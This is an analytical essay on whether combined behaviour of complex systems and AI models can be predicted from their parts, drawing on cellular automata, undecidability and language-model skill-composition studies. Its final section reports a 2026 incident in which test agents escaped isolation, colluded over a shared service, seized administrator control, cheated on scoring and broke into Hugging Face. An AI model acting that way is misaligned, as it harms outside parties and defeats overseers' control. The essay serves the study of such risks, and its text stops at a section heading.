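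Israeli and Goldenfeld's best example is rule 146, which produces an apparently random pattern. A cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours were black, or if it was white and exactly one neighbour was black. They replaced each block of three cells with one new cell, which is black only if all three are. The new cells obey rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black, so solid black areas shrink steadily from both ends.

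This works because, under rule 146, three black cells in a row can arise only from five black cells in a row one step earlier, and so from nine in a row three steps earlier. We can therefore predict, without simulating the disorder around it, that a solid black stretch of 1,001 cells will lose one cell at each end per step and shrink to a single cell after 500 steps.

They found such a simplification for 240 of the 256 rules. They do not know whether they failed on the other 16 for a deep reason or because their computers were too slow.

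The result is weaker evidence about irreducible systems than it sounds, because nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. According to Israeli and Goldenfeld, rule 110 was the only one of the 256 with such a proof, and the simple description they found for it is trivial. A certain sequence of five cells can appear in the first row but never afterwards, so a new cell defined as black only for that sequence turns white after one step and stays white. This prediction about an irreducible system is correct but of little use. They point out that one can easily construct a more interesting example by running rule 110 and rule 128 side by side and looking only at the second. That example proves the point in principle, but it is rather artificial.

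Israeli and Goldenfeld also chose their questions after seeing which ones had easy answers. A safety tester cannot do that, because the tester has a particular question, such as whether the system will break into a network, and a simple description that leaves out the answer is of no use. Even a yes-or-no question can be hard to answer. Bedau knew of no way to find out whether the R pentomino grows for ever except by following every cell.

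Prediction is easier when there is reason to think that the feature of interest doesn't depend on the details. Bedau describes a computer model of simple creatures that look for food and pass on their genes with random changes. Each creature also has a gene that sets its mutation rate. Bedau and his colleagues expected mutation rates to settle where evolution could keep useful discoveries but still try new things, and the rates did. At step 333,333 of one run, they scrambled all the genes that controlled behaviour, which left nothing worth keeping. If their explanation was right, mutation rates should then rise for a while and fall, and they did, although nobody could have said in advance which creatures would survive.

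### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. A simple example is to take a number between 0 and 1, double it, and keep only the part after the decimal point:

$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t \bmod 1.$$

Any error in the first number doubles at each step. If a forecaster knows that number to within one part in a million, the error is as large as the whole range after 20 steps, and the forecast is worthless. Measuring the first number a thousand times more accurately allows only ten more steps.

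Yet this process has an exact shortcut. The number after $t$ steps is $2^t x_0 \bmod 1$, so someone who knew $x_0$ exactly could calculate any step directly. In the Game of Life, every cell is either alive or dead, so the starting state can be known exactly, but for many patterns nobody knows a shortcut. Predicting further ahead takes better measurements in a chaotic system and more computing in an irreducible one. Some systems, such as the weather, present both difficulties. Bedau counts chaos as one of several sources of weak emergence.

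Broad predictions are also possible for chaotic systems. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, describe a chaotic system that can end up circling in either of two regions. A simplified description may be enough to predict which region, even though the system's exact path can't be predicted. If one region is safe and the other is not, this broad prediction may be sufficient.

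### Questions that no general method can answer

A yes-or-no question about a class of systems is undecidable if no single method gives the right answer for every member of the class. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will eventually stop, is undecidable. John Conway, the mathematician who invented the Game of Life, proved that its patterns can work as a universal computer, so no single method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down.

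Particular patterns may still be easy to decide. The R pentomino settles down, and the glider clearly never stops moving. Whether a pattern will settle within a fixed number of steps, such as a million, is also decidable, because we can run it for that many steps and check. The run leaves open whether the pattern will ever settle only if it is still changing at the end, since it might settle at the next step or never.

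*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) found the same limit in physics. The paper considers a square grid of quantum particles in which each particle interacts only with its neighbours and the interactions are the same everywhere. The spectral gap is the difference between the lowest energy the system can have and the next lowest, and it determines much of how a material behaves at low temperatures. Roughly, a system is gapped if this difference stays above some fixed amount however large the grid becomes, and gapless if the energies above the lowest merge into a continuous band.

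For every whole number $n$, Cubitt and colleagues constructed a set of interactions that makes the grid's lowest-energy state represent the run of a universal computer on input $n$. The system has a gap of at least 1 if the computer stops, and is gapless if it never stops. A method that could always tell from a description of the interactions whether the system has a gap would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

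The theorem covers only grids that grow without limit and methods that must work for every set of interactions. Physicists have settled whether a gap exists in a number of specific models. Cubitt and colleagues also prove that, for any consistent system of axioms of the usual kind, there are individual models for which the axioms can neither prove nor disprove that a gap exists, but they cannot identify these models. This result also concerns only the infinite grid. For a finite grid, a computer can calculate the two lowest energies from a finite table of numbers, as accurately as anyone likes, given enough time.

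A question can be decidable and still take too long to answer in practice. For a 10 by 10 grid of particles with two states each, a table with one row per configuration has $2^{100}$ rows, or about $10^{30}$. Similarly, any closed, deterministic program on a computer with 300 bits of memory must stop or start repeating itself within $2^{300}$ steps, so its halting problem is decidable, but $2^{300}$ is larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

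The theorem implies that a long run of tests on small systems can give the wrong answer about a larger one, even when the parts and their interactions are completely known and every part follows the same rule. Physicists usually study larger and larger finite grids and assume that the trend continues. But some of the systems that Cubitt and colleagues constructed look gapless up to a certain size, and then a gap suddenly appears. That size can be arbitrarily large, and no general method can calculate it.

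The systems are highly artificial, however, and Cubitt and colleagues did not know whether small changes would spoil the result. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, examine a later version in which the particles form a line. The construction divides the line into segments, and the markers between them depend on energies that cancel exactly. They add a tiny energy penalty to each marker. The advantage of forming a segment shrinks very quickly with its length, so beyond some length the penalty outweighs it. Programs that need a longer segment to stop no longer affect the gap, so the problem becomes decidable by checking lines up to a certain finite length, however small the penalty is.

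It is unclear whether this also works for the original grid, which has a more rigid structure. So the result on extrapolation shows that there is no general guarantee, but it gives no reason to expect sudden late changes in any ordinary material, let alone in an AI system.

### Unpredictable in principle, or just difficult?

Some social scientists have argued that organisations and societies, which are much less tidy than grids of cells, are unpredictable in principle. *Social Emergence and Unpredictability* (Lohse, 2025) compares three such arguments with what social scientists do in practice.

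The sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that an organisation's response to something like a tax reform depends on internal structures built up over its whole history, and that outsiders cannot know these in enough detail to predict the response. Lohse answers that researchers can interview staff, read internal guidelines and trace past decisions. They cannot know what each person is thinking, but they usually look instead for stable patterns in how organisations behave, which are often enough for a rough forecast.

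A second argument appeals to chaos. Showing that a system is chaotic in the technical sense requires a mathematical model of it in which arbitrarily small differences grow in the right way. It is hard to see how to build one for the collapse of East Germany, where a tiny cause looks to have had an enormous effect. In November 1989 a spokesman for the ruling party improvised an answer at a press conference, the Berlin Wall opened that night, and within a year the country no longer existed. It isn't even clear which variables to measure or where the system ends and the rest of the Cold War begins. Lohse finds no undisputed example of chaos in any social system, and even the evidence from stock markets is controversial.

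The third argument, which applies Broad's idea to societies, is that there may be basic laws linking individuals to groups that nobody could work out by studying individuals alone. Lohse thinks this is possible, but points out that chemists in the 1920s knew a great deal about atoms when they failed to predict compounds. Social scientists know far less about individual people, so their failures are poor evidence that such laws exist.

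Lohse argues persuasively against the claim of unpredictability in principle, but his standard for prediction is modest. He counts a forecast as successful if it explains a development and makes it more likely than average, and he admits that this may favour his side. A forecaster could meet that standard for years and still fail to predict the night the Berlin Wall opened. For someone worried about a single disastrous event, it matters little whether the forecast failed because of chaos, hidden structure or ordinary complexity.

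### Running the whole before it matters

Lohse argues that a simulation can count as a prediction, in reply to an objection Bedau mentions, that the simulator only watches the process unfold. Lohse uses a model by the economist Thomas Schelling in which two types of people live on a grid, and each person moves if too many neighbours are of the other type. Separate neighbourhoods form even when people tolerate a large majority of the other type. If a real town worked this way, a computer could show the result in minutes, years before it happened. Most people would call that a prediction, and scientists routinely forecast complex systems this way.

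Lohse's answer depends on the computer finishing before the real events happen and on the model resembling the town. It also helps that running the program does not affect the real residents. A Life pattern meets all these conditions, because an exact copy is available and running it cannot hurt anyone.

An AI model is easier to copy than a town, since the developer has the actual program. But a system in use is open, because what it does also depends on users, tools, websites and other AI systems. Bedau notes that predicting an open system would require knowing all these influences in advance, and a developer has to guess them. Many trial runs can show roughly how often a behaviour occurs, as they did for gliders. For example, 3,000 independent trials without a failure are good evidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, which still allows up to about 1,000 failures in a million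 real uses. The estimate also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both, which is doubtful if the model can recognise a test.

The developer can make the trials more realistic by giving the system access to real tools, users and networks. Each addition reduces the guesswork but also makes the trial less isolated. If only a run under fully real conditions will show what the system does, the developer learns about the harm by causing it, which is acceptable only if someone can still put the first failure right.

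## How well do separately measured skills predict combined skills in language models?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) lists dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. One is Word in Context, a test in which the model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance, and its developers suspected they had chosen the wrong type of model. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type with 540 billion parameters, later scored well above chance.

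*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the apparent jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and the model gets credit only if all five digits are right. If it gets each digit right 50% of the time, independently of the others, it gets 3% of whole answers right. At 80% per digit it gets 33% right, and at 95% it gets 77%, so steady progress on digits can look like a sudden jump when only whole answers are scored. Quanta Magazine reports that when the three researchers rescored addition problems to credit partly correct answers, the gains became gradual.

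Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation and thought it incomplete at best, because sudden gains also occurred on multiple-choice tests. But marking each choice right or wrong can also hide gradual progress, since the model may assign increasing probability to the right option before picking it. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) checked this on two large sets of exam questions, scoring models by the probability they gave the right option as well as by accuracy. Under both scores, performance began to improve only once the model's error at predicting text had fallen below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the case for continuous scores but still reports discontinuous behaviour. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness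 as contested.

Schaeffer told Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". His claim goes beyond the data, which concern one skill at a time. The five-digit sum is more informative, since a right answer is a combination of right digits. Someone who needs correct sums still sees a jump, however finely a researcher scores the digits. The finer score lets a tester predict the jump, but only if the tester knows how accuracy on digits translates into accuracy on answers, which may not be known. On six tasks, Wei and colleagues found that a finer measure improved in small models whose accuracy was still near chance, but it did not let them predict the model size at which accuracy would rise sharply.

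### Smooth parts and a sharp whole

The same arithmetic applies to separate abilities. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, imagine a task that requires $n$ abilities. In each step of training, the model has a probability $p$ of learning any ability it still lacks. The probability that it has learned a given ability within $t$ steps is $1-(1-p)^t$, and the probability that it has learned all of them is

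$$P = \left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $n = 5$, the formula gives:

| Training steps | Has learned a given ability | Has learned all five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 12% |
| 20 | 88% | 52% |
| 30 | 96% | 81% |

Someone who tested only the combined task would see almost no improvement for five steps and then a steep rise. Knowing $p$ and $n$ would let them calculate the whole curve exactly in advance, even though the effects of the abilities do not add up.

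The delay also grows slowly as a task requires more abilities. The model has an even chance of having all five abilities after 20 steps, all 50 after 41 steps, and all 500 after 63 steps, so each tenfold increase in the number of abilities adds only about 22 steps. If real training worked this way, a dangerous task would not stay beyond a model's abilities for long just because it required a great many skills.

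The formula assumes that the model learns each ability independently and never forgets one. It also assumes that a model with all the abilities can combine them. This last assumption is the doubtful one, because testers are trying to find out whether it is true.

Okawa and colleagues experimented on image generators instead of language models. They trained a model to draw circles or triangles, in red or blue, large or small, using only four of the eight combinations. The training data left out small blue triangles, which differ in at least two features from every combination it included. The ability to draw them appeared suddenly, late in training, and colour was the feature that delayed it.

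This supports the formula less than it seems to, because Okawa and colleagues defined accuracy as the product of three scores, for shape, colour and size, so the multiplication is built into the scoring. The way the model learned colour also fits the formula poorly. Around the 20th pass through the data, the model learned to use blue in new combinations that differed from a training combination in only one feature. It did not use blue for the small triangle until about the 40th pass. A tester who checked blue on those easier images after 30 passes would have concluded that the model had learned it, and would have expected a small blue triangle too soon.

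Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argue that making a model and its training data ten times larger roughly doubles the number of skills it can combine equally well. They assume that each piece of text requires a random handful of skills, and that a model's avoidable errors in predicting text reflect failures to understand it. Earlier experiments had shown that a tenfold increase in scale roughly halves these errors. As a rough illustration, suppose a model fails on a text requiring four skills whenever it fails at any one of them. While errors are rare, its error rate on such texts is about four times its error rate on a single skill. Halving the errors then lets the model handle eight skills as well as it used to handle four.

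Arora and Goyal prove a more careful version of this, in which competence at combinations improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. Most combinations cannot have appeared in training, since even 10,000 skills form over 400 trillion sets of four. They expect gradual progress on most tasks and think "slow emergence" would be a better name for it. But the theorem is about averages over random combinations, so a particular pair could be a large exception.

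An obvious way to predict a model's success rate on a combined task is to multiply its success rates on the parts. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) contains data that can check this method, from web tasks built by combining familiar components. On tasks with three components, Qwen3-8B succeeded 85% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 97%. If the components succeed or fail independently, Qwen3-8B gets each one right about 95% of the time and should complete about 65% of tasks with eight components, while GPT-4o-mini should complete about 92%. The actual rates were 19% for Qwen3-8B and 46% for GPT-4o-mini.

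Multiplying the success rates for single components therefore greatly overestimated how often the models would complete the combined tasks. Each component may be harder on a page with eight of them because the page is more cluttered. When the researchers added their own technique to help the agents, the same two models completed 61% and 88% of the eight-component tasks, so the low rates were not a fixed limit of the models.

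Robots show a similar gap. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) tested four models that turn instructions into robot movements. The models had seen demonstrations of picking up each object and of placing objects at each target, but not of every pairing of object and target. Their success rates were 46.5 to 94.1 percentage points lower on the new pairings than on the demonstrated ones.

### Forecasting success from what a task demands

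Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues had more success with a different method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They wrote 18 scales for rating what a question demands. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, five cover branches of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and its ratings on a sample agreed well with the consensus of five people.

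They then gave the questions to 15 language models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o1. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that are no more demanding on any other scale. For example, the largest Llama model they tested has an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

The simplest way to use these numbers is a weakest-link rule, which doesn't add abilities together but predicts that a model will probably fail if any one ability falls short of what the question demands. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands twice as much of the second ability as the model has. For their main forecasts, Zhou and colleagues used a more flexible statistical method, trained separately on each model's record of right and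 wrong answers.

They scored the forecasts by AUROC, the chance that the forecaster assigned a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecaster scores 1. For comparison, they trained a language model to forecast success from the wording of the questions.

| Questions the forecaster had not seen | Forecast from demands | Forecast from wording |
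|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings therefore helped most on unfamiliar material, where testers most need help. But the forecasts were worse for some of the strongest models, with a score on new benchmarks of 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, since a forecaster cannot learn where a model fails from questions the model mostly gets right.

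A score of 0.75 is useful for deciding which model to give a job to, but much less useful for ruling out a dangerous success. If the forecasts for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width, a forecaster with that score must flag about 63% of the failures to catch 90% of the successes.

The study is also only partial evidence that separate skills predict combined ones. Very few of the 16,108 questions demand a single ability, so the forecaster learned from many examples of the model using its abilities together. The result is good evidence that performance on mixed tasks can predict performance on other mixed tasks, but it does not show that 18 separate test scores would be enough without data on the combinations. All the questions were in text, and few required the kind of back-and-forth involved in an agent's work.

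Later researchers have extended the approach without removing these limits. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) uses 19,535 questions, none of which reaches level 5 on any of its eight abilities. Every question demands some skill with language, but 97% demand only a little, so the researchers had to check whether their method could estimate language ability at all. A related problem affects any attempt to test skills separately, because every written reasoning test also requires language. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) builds on Zhou and colleagues' questions to study propensities, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do.

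### New pairings of familiar parts

Coding agents offer a more direct test, because an agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, and developers pair them in many ways. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, give each model an ability $\theta_m$, each scaffold an ability $\theta_s$ and each task a difficulty $\beta$. The predicted probability of success is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m+\theta_s-\beta)}}.$$

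The abilities of the model and the scaffold add on the log-odds scale, so switching to a better scaffold multiplies every model's odds of success by the same factor. Suppose the factor is 4. A model that solved a task 5% of the time would then solve it about 17% of the time, and one that solved it 50% of the time would solve it 80% of the time. These gains of 12 and 30 percentage points differ, so the effects do not add in percentage points, but both gains can be predicted from one number for each model and one for each scaffold.

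To test the formula, Ge and colleagues hid the results of some agents whose model and scaffold had each appeared in other agents, but never together. They then forecast which tasks the hidden agents would solve, with an AUROC of 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fitting the formula to all the results, including the hidden ones, raised these scores only to 0.949 and 0.935, so there was little room for improvement.

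Some of this success requires no information about the agent. A forecast based only on how often other agents had solved each task scored 0.852 and 0.839. The predicted ability of a new pairing on SWE-bench Verified was off by 0.79 on average, enough that a predicted success rate of 50% could really be 31% or 69%. On new benchmarks, the best forecasts scored only 0.70 and 0.74.

Even so, this is the best evidence from language models that separate measurements can predict a combination. A scaffold does nothing without a model, so the measurements were separate only in the sense that Ge and colleagues had results for each model and scaffold in other pairings. They warn that the formula may stop working as developers train more models alongside specialised scaffolds. Those models and scaffolds would have been shaped to fit each other.

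Researchers can also partly predict how well models combine mathematical skill with different languages. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) covers 768 model-language pairs. It left out one language at a time and predicted each model's score in that language from the remaining data, with a typical error of about 6 percentage points. Some errors were much larger, such as for Apertus-70B, which scored 23% in English when the prediction was 75%.

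This is because the forecasts captured how hard each language is much better than they captured which models would do unusually well or badly in it. Features of the languages accounted for 92% of the variation in average difficulty between languages, but only 23% of the variation from these interactions between model and language. As with proteins and antibiotics, forecasts that are accurate on average can still be far off in individual cases.

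### Skills that work alone and fail together

In these studies, researchers tested skills that the models already had. Others have taught a model new skills one at a time, so that they know exactly which skills it has practised together.

In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) taught a language model new operations by adding invented words to its vocabulary. A language model turns every word it reads into lists of numbers. The researchers adjusted the numbers for an invented word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, until the word made the model perform a new operation. One such operation moves the last digit of a number to the front, so that 472 becomes 247. Another replaces even digits with 1 and odd digits with 0, so that 472 becomes 101.

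Researchers taught a model with half a billion parameters two invented words, training each alongside operations the model already knew but not alongside the other invented word. When a request used both words, the model combined the operations without further training, and did much better than it did from worked examples of each skill. The researchers also taught a model with 3 billion parameters to use two forms of argument, *modus ponens* and the statistical syllogism, from 300 examples of each. It could then use both in one short text at a high success rate.

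These results suggest that skills learned separately can work together, but Berthon and colleagues tried only one pair of new skills in each setting. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (November 2026) reports a much broader test with the same kind of learned block. The researchers taught models six operations on digits and six edits to a short record containing a name and a total, then tested the models on ordered pairs of these skills. For example, moving the first digit of 26647378 to the end gives 66473782, and then swapping neighbouring digits gives 66747328.

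The researchers ran each pair in two ways. In the first, the model received both blocks in a single call and had to give the final answer straight away. In the second, it applied the first block in one call and wrote down the result, then applied the second block to that result in another call.

| Skills | Model | One call | Two calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.4% | 100.0% |
| Digits | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.3% | 99.9% |
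| Digits | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 88.2% |
| Digits | Gemma-3-1B | 2.7% | 100.0% |
| Records | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.6% | 100.0% |
| Records | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.1% | 100.0% |
| Records | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 99.0% |

The 88.2% figure includes a training run in which one block failed to learn its operation. Without that run, the figure is 98.1%. Nearly all the blocks worked at least 90% of the time alone. If two such blocks succeeded or failed independently, they would work together at least 81% of the time. In one call, they actually worked together at most 7.6% of the time on average.

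Two calls give the model more computation and a written intermediate result, so the comparison does not isolate a single cause. A tester who required an immediate answer would conclude that these skills hardly combine, even though the same model gets nearly perfect results on the same blocks when it can write down one intermediate step. Agents generally work in many steps, so a one-step test could badly underestimate what they can do.

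The two studies conflict less than they seem to. When the November researchers repeated Berthon and colleagues' digit experiment, they got 12.5% to 13.6% with the two skills in one order and 44.0% to 89.8% in the other. The average over both orders fell within the range that Berthon and colleagues had reported, so their success was real, but the pair works fairly well in only one order.

### The same separate scores, with different results

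In its most informative experiment, *When Skills Fail to Compose* retrained each digit skill next to fixed partner blocks, and the skills learned to work with those partners. It then replaced each partner with another block trained separately to perform the same operation. Every retrained skill and every replacement was at least 90% accurate on its own.

| Partner block | Median accuracy together, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Median accuracy together, Qwen2.5-1.5B |
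|---|---|---|
| The block from training | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| A new block for the same operation | 12.7% | 0.5% |
| A block for an operation left out of training | 0% | 0% |

Separate scores on two skills are not enough to predict how well a model combines them. To be right about the smaller model, a rule that used only those scores would have to predict about 98% in one case and about 13% in the other, even though both separate scores were at least 90% in each case. The separate scores did vary a little above 90%, but such small differences are very unlikely to explain a gap of 85 points.

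A tester who also knew how the researchers had trained the skills could predict the result with a simple rule: a skill works only with blocks used in its training. This rule fits all three rows of the table. It also fits another result from the same study, a median accuracy of 100% when the new digit skills were combined with operations the model already knew and that had been used in their training. The researchers found this pattern only after seeing the results, and it has exceptions. One block for reversing digits also worked with an addition block that had not been used in its training. The rule is still far better than any prediction based on separate scores alone, though a single trial of the pair would be better than the rule.

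Testing each skill more thoroughly on its own does not necessarily solve the problem, because a skill can pass a test that copies the layout of a combination and still fail in the combination itself. The researchers found that leaving 20 empty positions between a block and the digits it acts on almost completely suppressed the skill in 63 of 66 cases. They then retrained the skills to work despite filler. On the smallest model, all 18 retrained skills worked with filler as long as another block. But when a real second skill replaced the filler, it suppressed the first in 73 of 81 cases.

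The researchers also looked inside the models for the cause of the failures. Copying internal activity from a working case into a failing one raised accuracy by at least 10 percentage points in 19 of 30 cases, but they found no single mechanism behind the failures. Nobody yet knows the composition rule for these blocks, and as far as the simpler tests show, the blocks are also context-dependent. But nothing here suggests strong emergence, since the researchers have every number in the model and can find out what a pair does by running it for a few seconds.

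Scores for separate skills can also go out of date. Using eight examples of a failed combination, the researchers could adjust one of the two blocks to make the pair work better. But median accuracy on that block's original task then fell to between 0.9% and 23.0%, depending on the model and the block. Median accuracy stayed between 88.9% and 99.0% when they also rehearsed the original task during the repair. Developers update their models often, and an update that improves one combination could damage skills that passed an earlier test.

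### Errors in both directions

Other experiments suggest that models often have two skills but do not recognise that a task calls for both. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, gave 12 openly available models worked examples of two simple tasks, and some of the tasks combined. In one test, a star before two words meant "replace each word with its opposite", and a hash sign after them meant "swap them". With both signs, "Rich Humble" should become "Proud Poor".

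Models did better at the combined task when given more examples of it, but more examples of the simple tasks usually made them worse, apparently because they often copied one simple task and ignored the other. Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% as the number of examples of each simple task rose from 2 to 30. Performance improved when Liu and colleagues laid out the examples to show which step each one illustrated, because this gave the models the information they lacked about how the skills fitted together.

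Isolated tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reports that models may perform individual steps reliably and still struggle to choose between them and move from one to the next. But it also warns that testing a step in isolation may miss a skill that the model can use during a longer task. Missing a skill is the more worrying error for safety testing, because a developer who sees a model fail at each step of an attack in isolation might wrongly conclude that it can't carry out the attack.

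A combined task sometimes requires a skill that the tester didn't list. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trained a model to organise numbers into a tree that can be searched quickly, then asked it to do the same with points on a plane. The new task also requires dividing the points along a chosen direction, and the earlier training helped little. This failure is better evidence of how hard it is to list every skill a task needs than of how skills combine.

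### How far the results carry

The failures in *When Skills Fail to Compose* come from models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on artificial tasks, with skills stored as blocks of learned numbers. The replacement test covers only the two smallest Qwen models. Agents in real use mostly get new skills as written instructions or program code. The paper also tested written instructions for the record edits on the largest model. The instructions worked about as well in one call as in two for 16 of the 18 pairs of edits to different fields, while the learned blocks interfered with each other on all 18. The written instructions still interfered on all six pairs of edits to the total whose order mattered.

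Larger models may well combine skills more reliably, as Arora and Goyal's theory suggests. That would make forecasts based on separate skill scores more accurate, but it would also increase the number of dangerous skill combinations that work.

Ge and colleagues' formula has one term for the model and one for the scaffold, so they left out agents that use more than one model. They suggest that a later version could give each group of models a joint ability score. Testers could then compare groups, but they would have to run each group to learn its score because its members' scores would not be enough to predict it.

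## Do surprising incidents show that combined behaviour was unforeseeable?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity problems. Each agent was meant to work alone in a sealed-off environment, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI attributed the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events".

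Surprise shows that an event was unpredicted, but not that it was unpredictable. Three checks help to tell the difference:

1. Did anyone forecast the event beforehand?
2. Could an informed team have inferred it from the separate test results?
3. Would a whole-system test have shown it?

Whether an incident was foreseeable depends on how detailed its description is. "Agents under test break into another company's computers" is much easier to forecast than "700 agents attack Hugging Face on 11 July to find out how their test is marked".

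### What combined in the Hugging Face attack

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports findings from six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

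Many of the agents had impossible tasks, which the test's designers had not intended. Some of these agents looked for ways to cheat and noticed traces of one another in an internal service they all used. From 8 to 13 July they sent over 70,000 messages and files through it. One agent became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. Judging from their written reasoning, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would also check how they had got their answers. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have handed in their answers and passed. Anyone forecasting the attack in detail would have had to forecast this mistaken belief.

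Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others, which a lone agent cannot do. But the group sometimes broke down into conflicts, and by 13 July it had not found a general way to fool the scorer. The investigators add that they would need further experiments to know how hard the milestones were. Cyber skill and communication very likely had more effect together than separately, but nobody has measured the interaction.

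### Had anyone forecast it?

People had forecast this kind of event. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that the worst cases would combine several dangerous capabilities. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) names collusion as one of three main ways that groups of AI systems can fail. It also lists "emergent agency", in which a group has goals or abilities that its members lack, among the factors that raise the risk. *Can AI Go Rogue?*, by SuanNi, summarises a May 2026 METR report which found that agents could secretly start small unauthorised operations and often cheated to raise their scores.

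Hugging Face also said, in a 16 July statement quoted by KQED, that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting. Hugging Face did not yet know that the attack came from another company's test, so it probably meant a broader forecast of attacks run by AI.

General warnings like these are easy to make and would not have helped anyone at OpenAI decide which test to stop, but they do show that someone had already thought of such a thing.

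### What could OpenAI have inferred?

OpenAI knew something about each part of the combined behaviour. It used ExploitGym to measure cyber skill, had studied cheating by AI systems for a decade, and trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool.

Those facts alone would probably not have been enough to predict the attack. Laboratory experiments show that separate scores can be a poor guide to how skills combine. The scores also measure what an agent can do, not whether it would help strangers to cheat. Testing each agent alone could not have shown this, because there would have been no strangers to help.

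But OpenAI had more evidence than separate scores. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on the same internal service, and some got onto the internet without permission. An internal team saw examples of both. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the service as a message board, and staff decided to let the run continue. On 5 July, after the service crashed, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. Staff took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were using a new message board the next day.

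OpenAI found further evidence when it searched its records after the attack. Cheating had increased over the training runs behind the main model involved. In one of those runs, attempts to probe forbidden systems had also become more common, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply. On 13 May, an agent in training had used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face login. Somebody had to look for this evidence and tell the people in charge, but they did not need a new theory of how capabilities combine. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know about the message board in early July.

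OpenAI's phrase "rare and unexpected confluence" is also doubtful. It refers to the combination of impossible tasks, models that keep trying for a long time, and messages from other agents. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved. Those 198 are 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that came up on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents also became more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. These conditions did not coincide by chance. An agent that cannot solve its task and does not give up will tend to look for another way, and that search led agents to the board.

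### Would running the whole system have shown it?

OpenAI discovered the behaviour in July, when it tested the models, the tools and the shared service together. Because the tests were not properly isolated, they harmed Hugging Face.

A contained run might have shown the same thing. The messages and the unauthorised internet access had already appeared on a smaller scale in the May training runs. OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

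Anthropic later built a simplified simulation in which a model finds notes from other agents explaining how to attack Hugging Face. Eight of its models never carried out the attack. A variant Anthropic had trained to be more willing to cheat attacked in 38% of runs. A safe test can therefore bring out this behaviour in a model disposed to it, though Anthropic knew what to simulate because the real attack had already happened.

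The results also depend on which version of the complete system is tested. In early experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it supplies with its products can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym, so a thorough test of the finished product might well have missed what happened in the laboratory.

### California's claim

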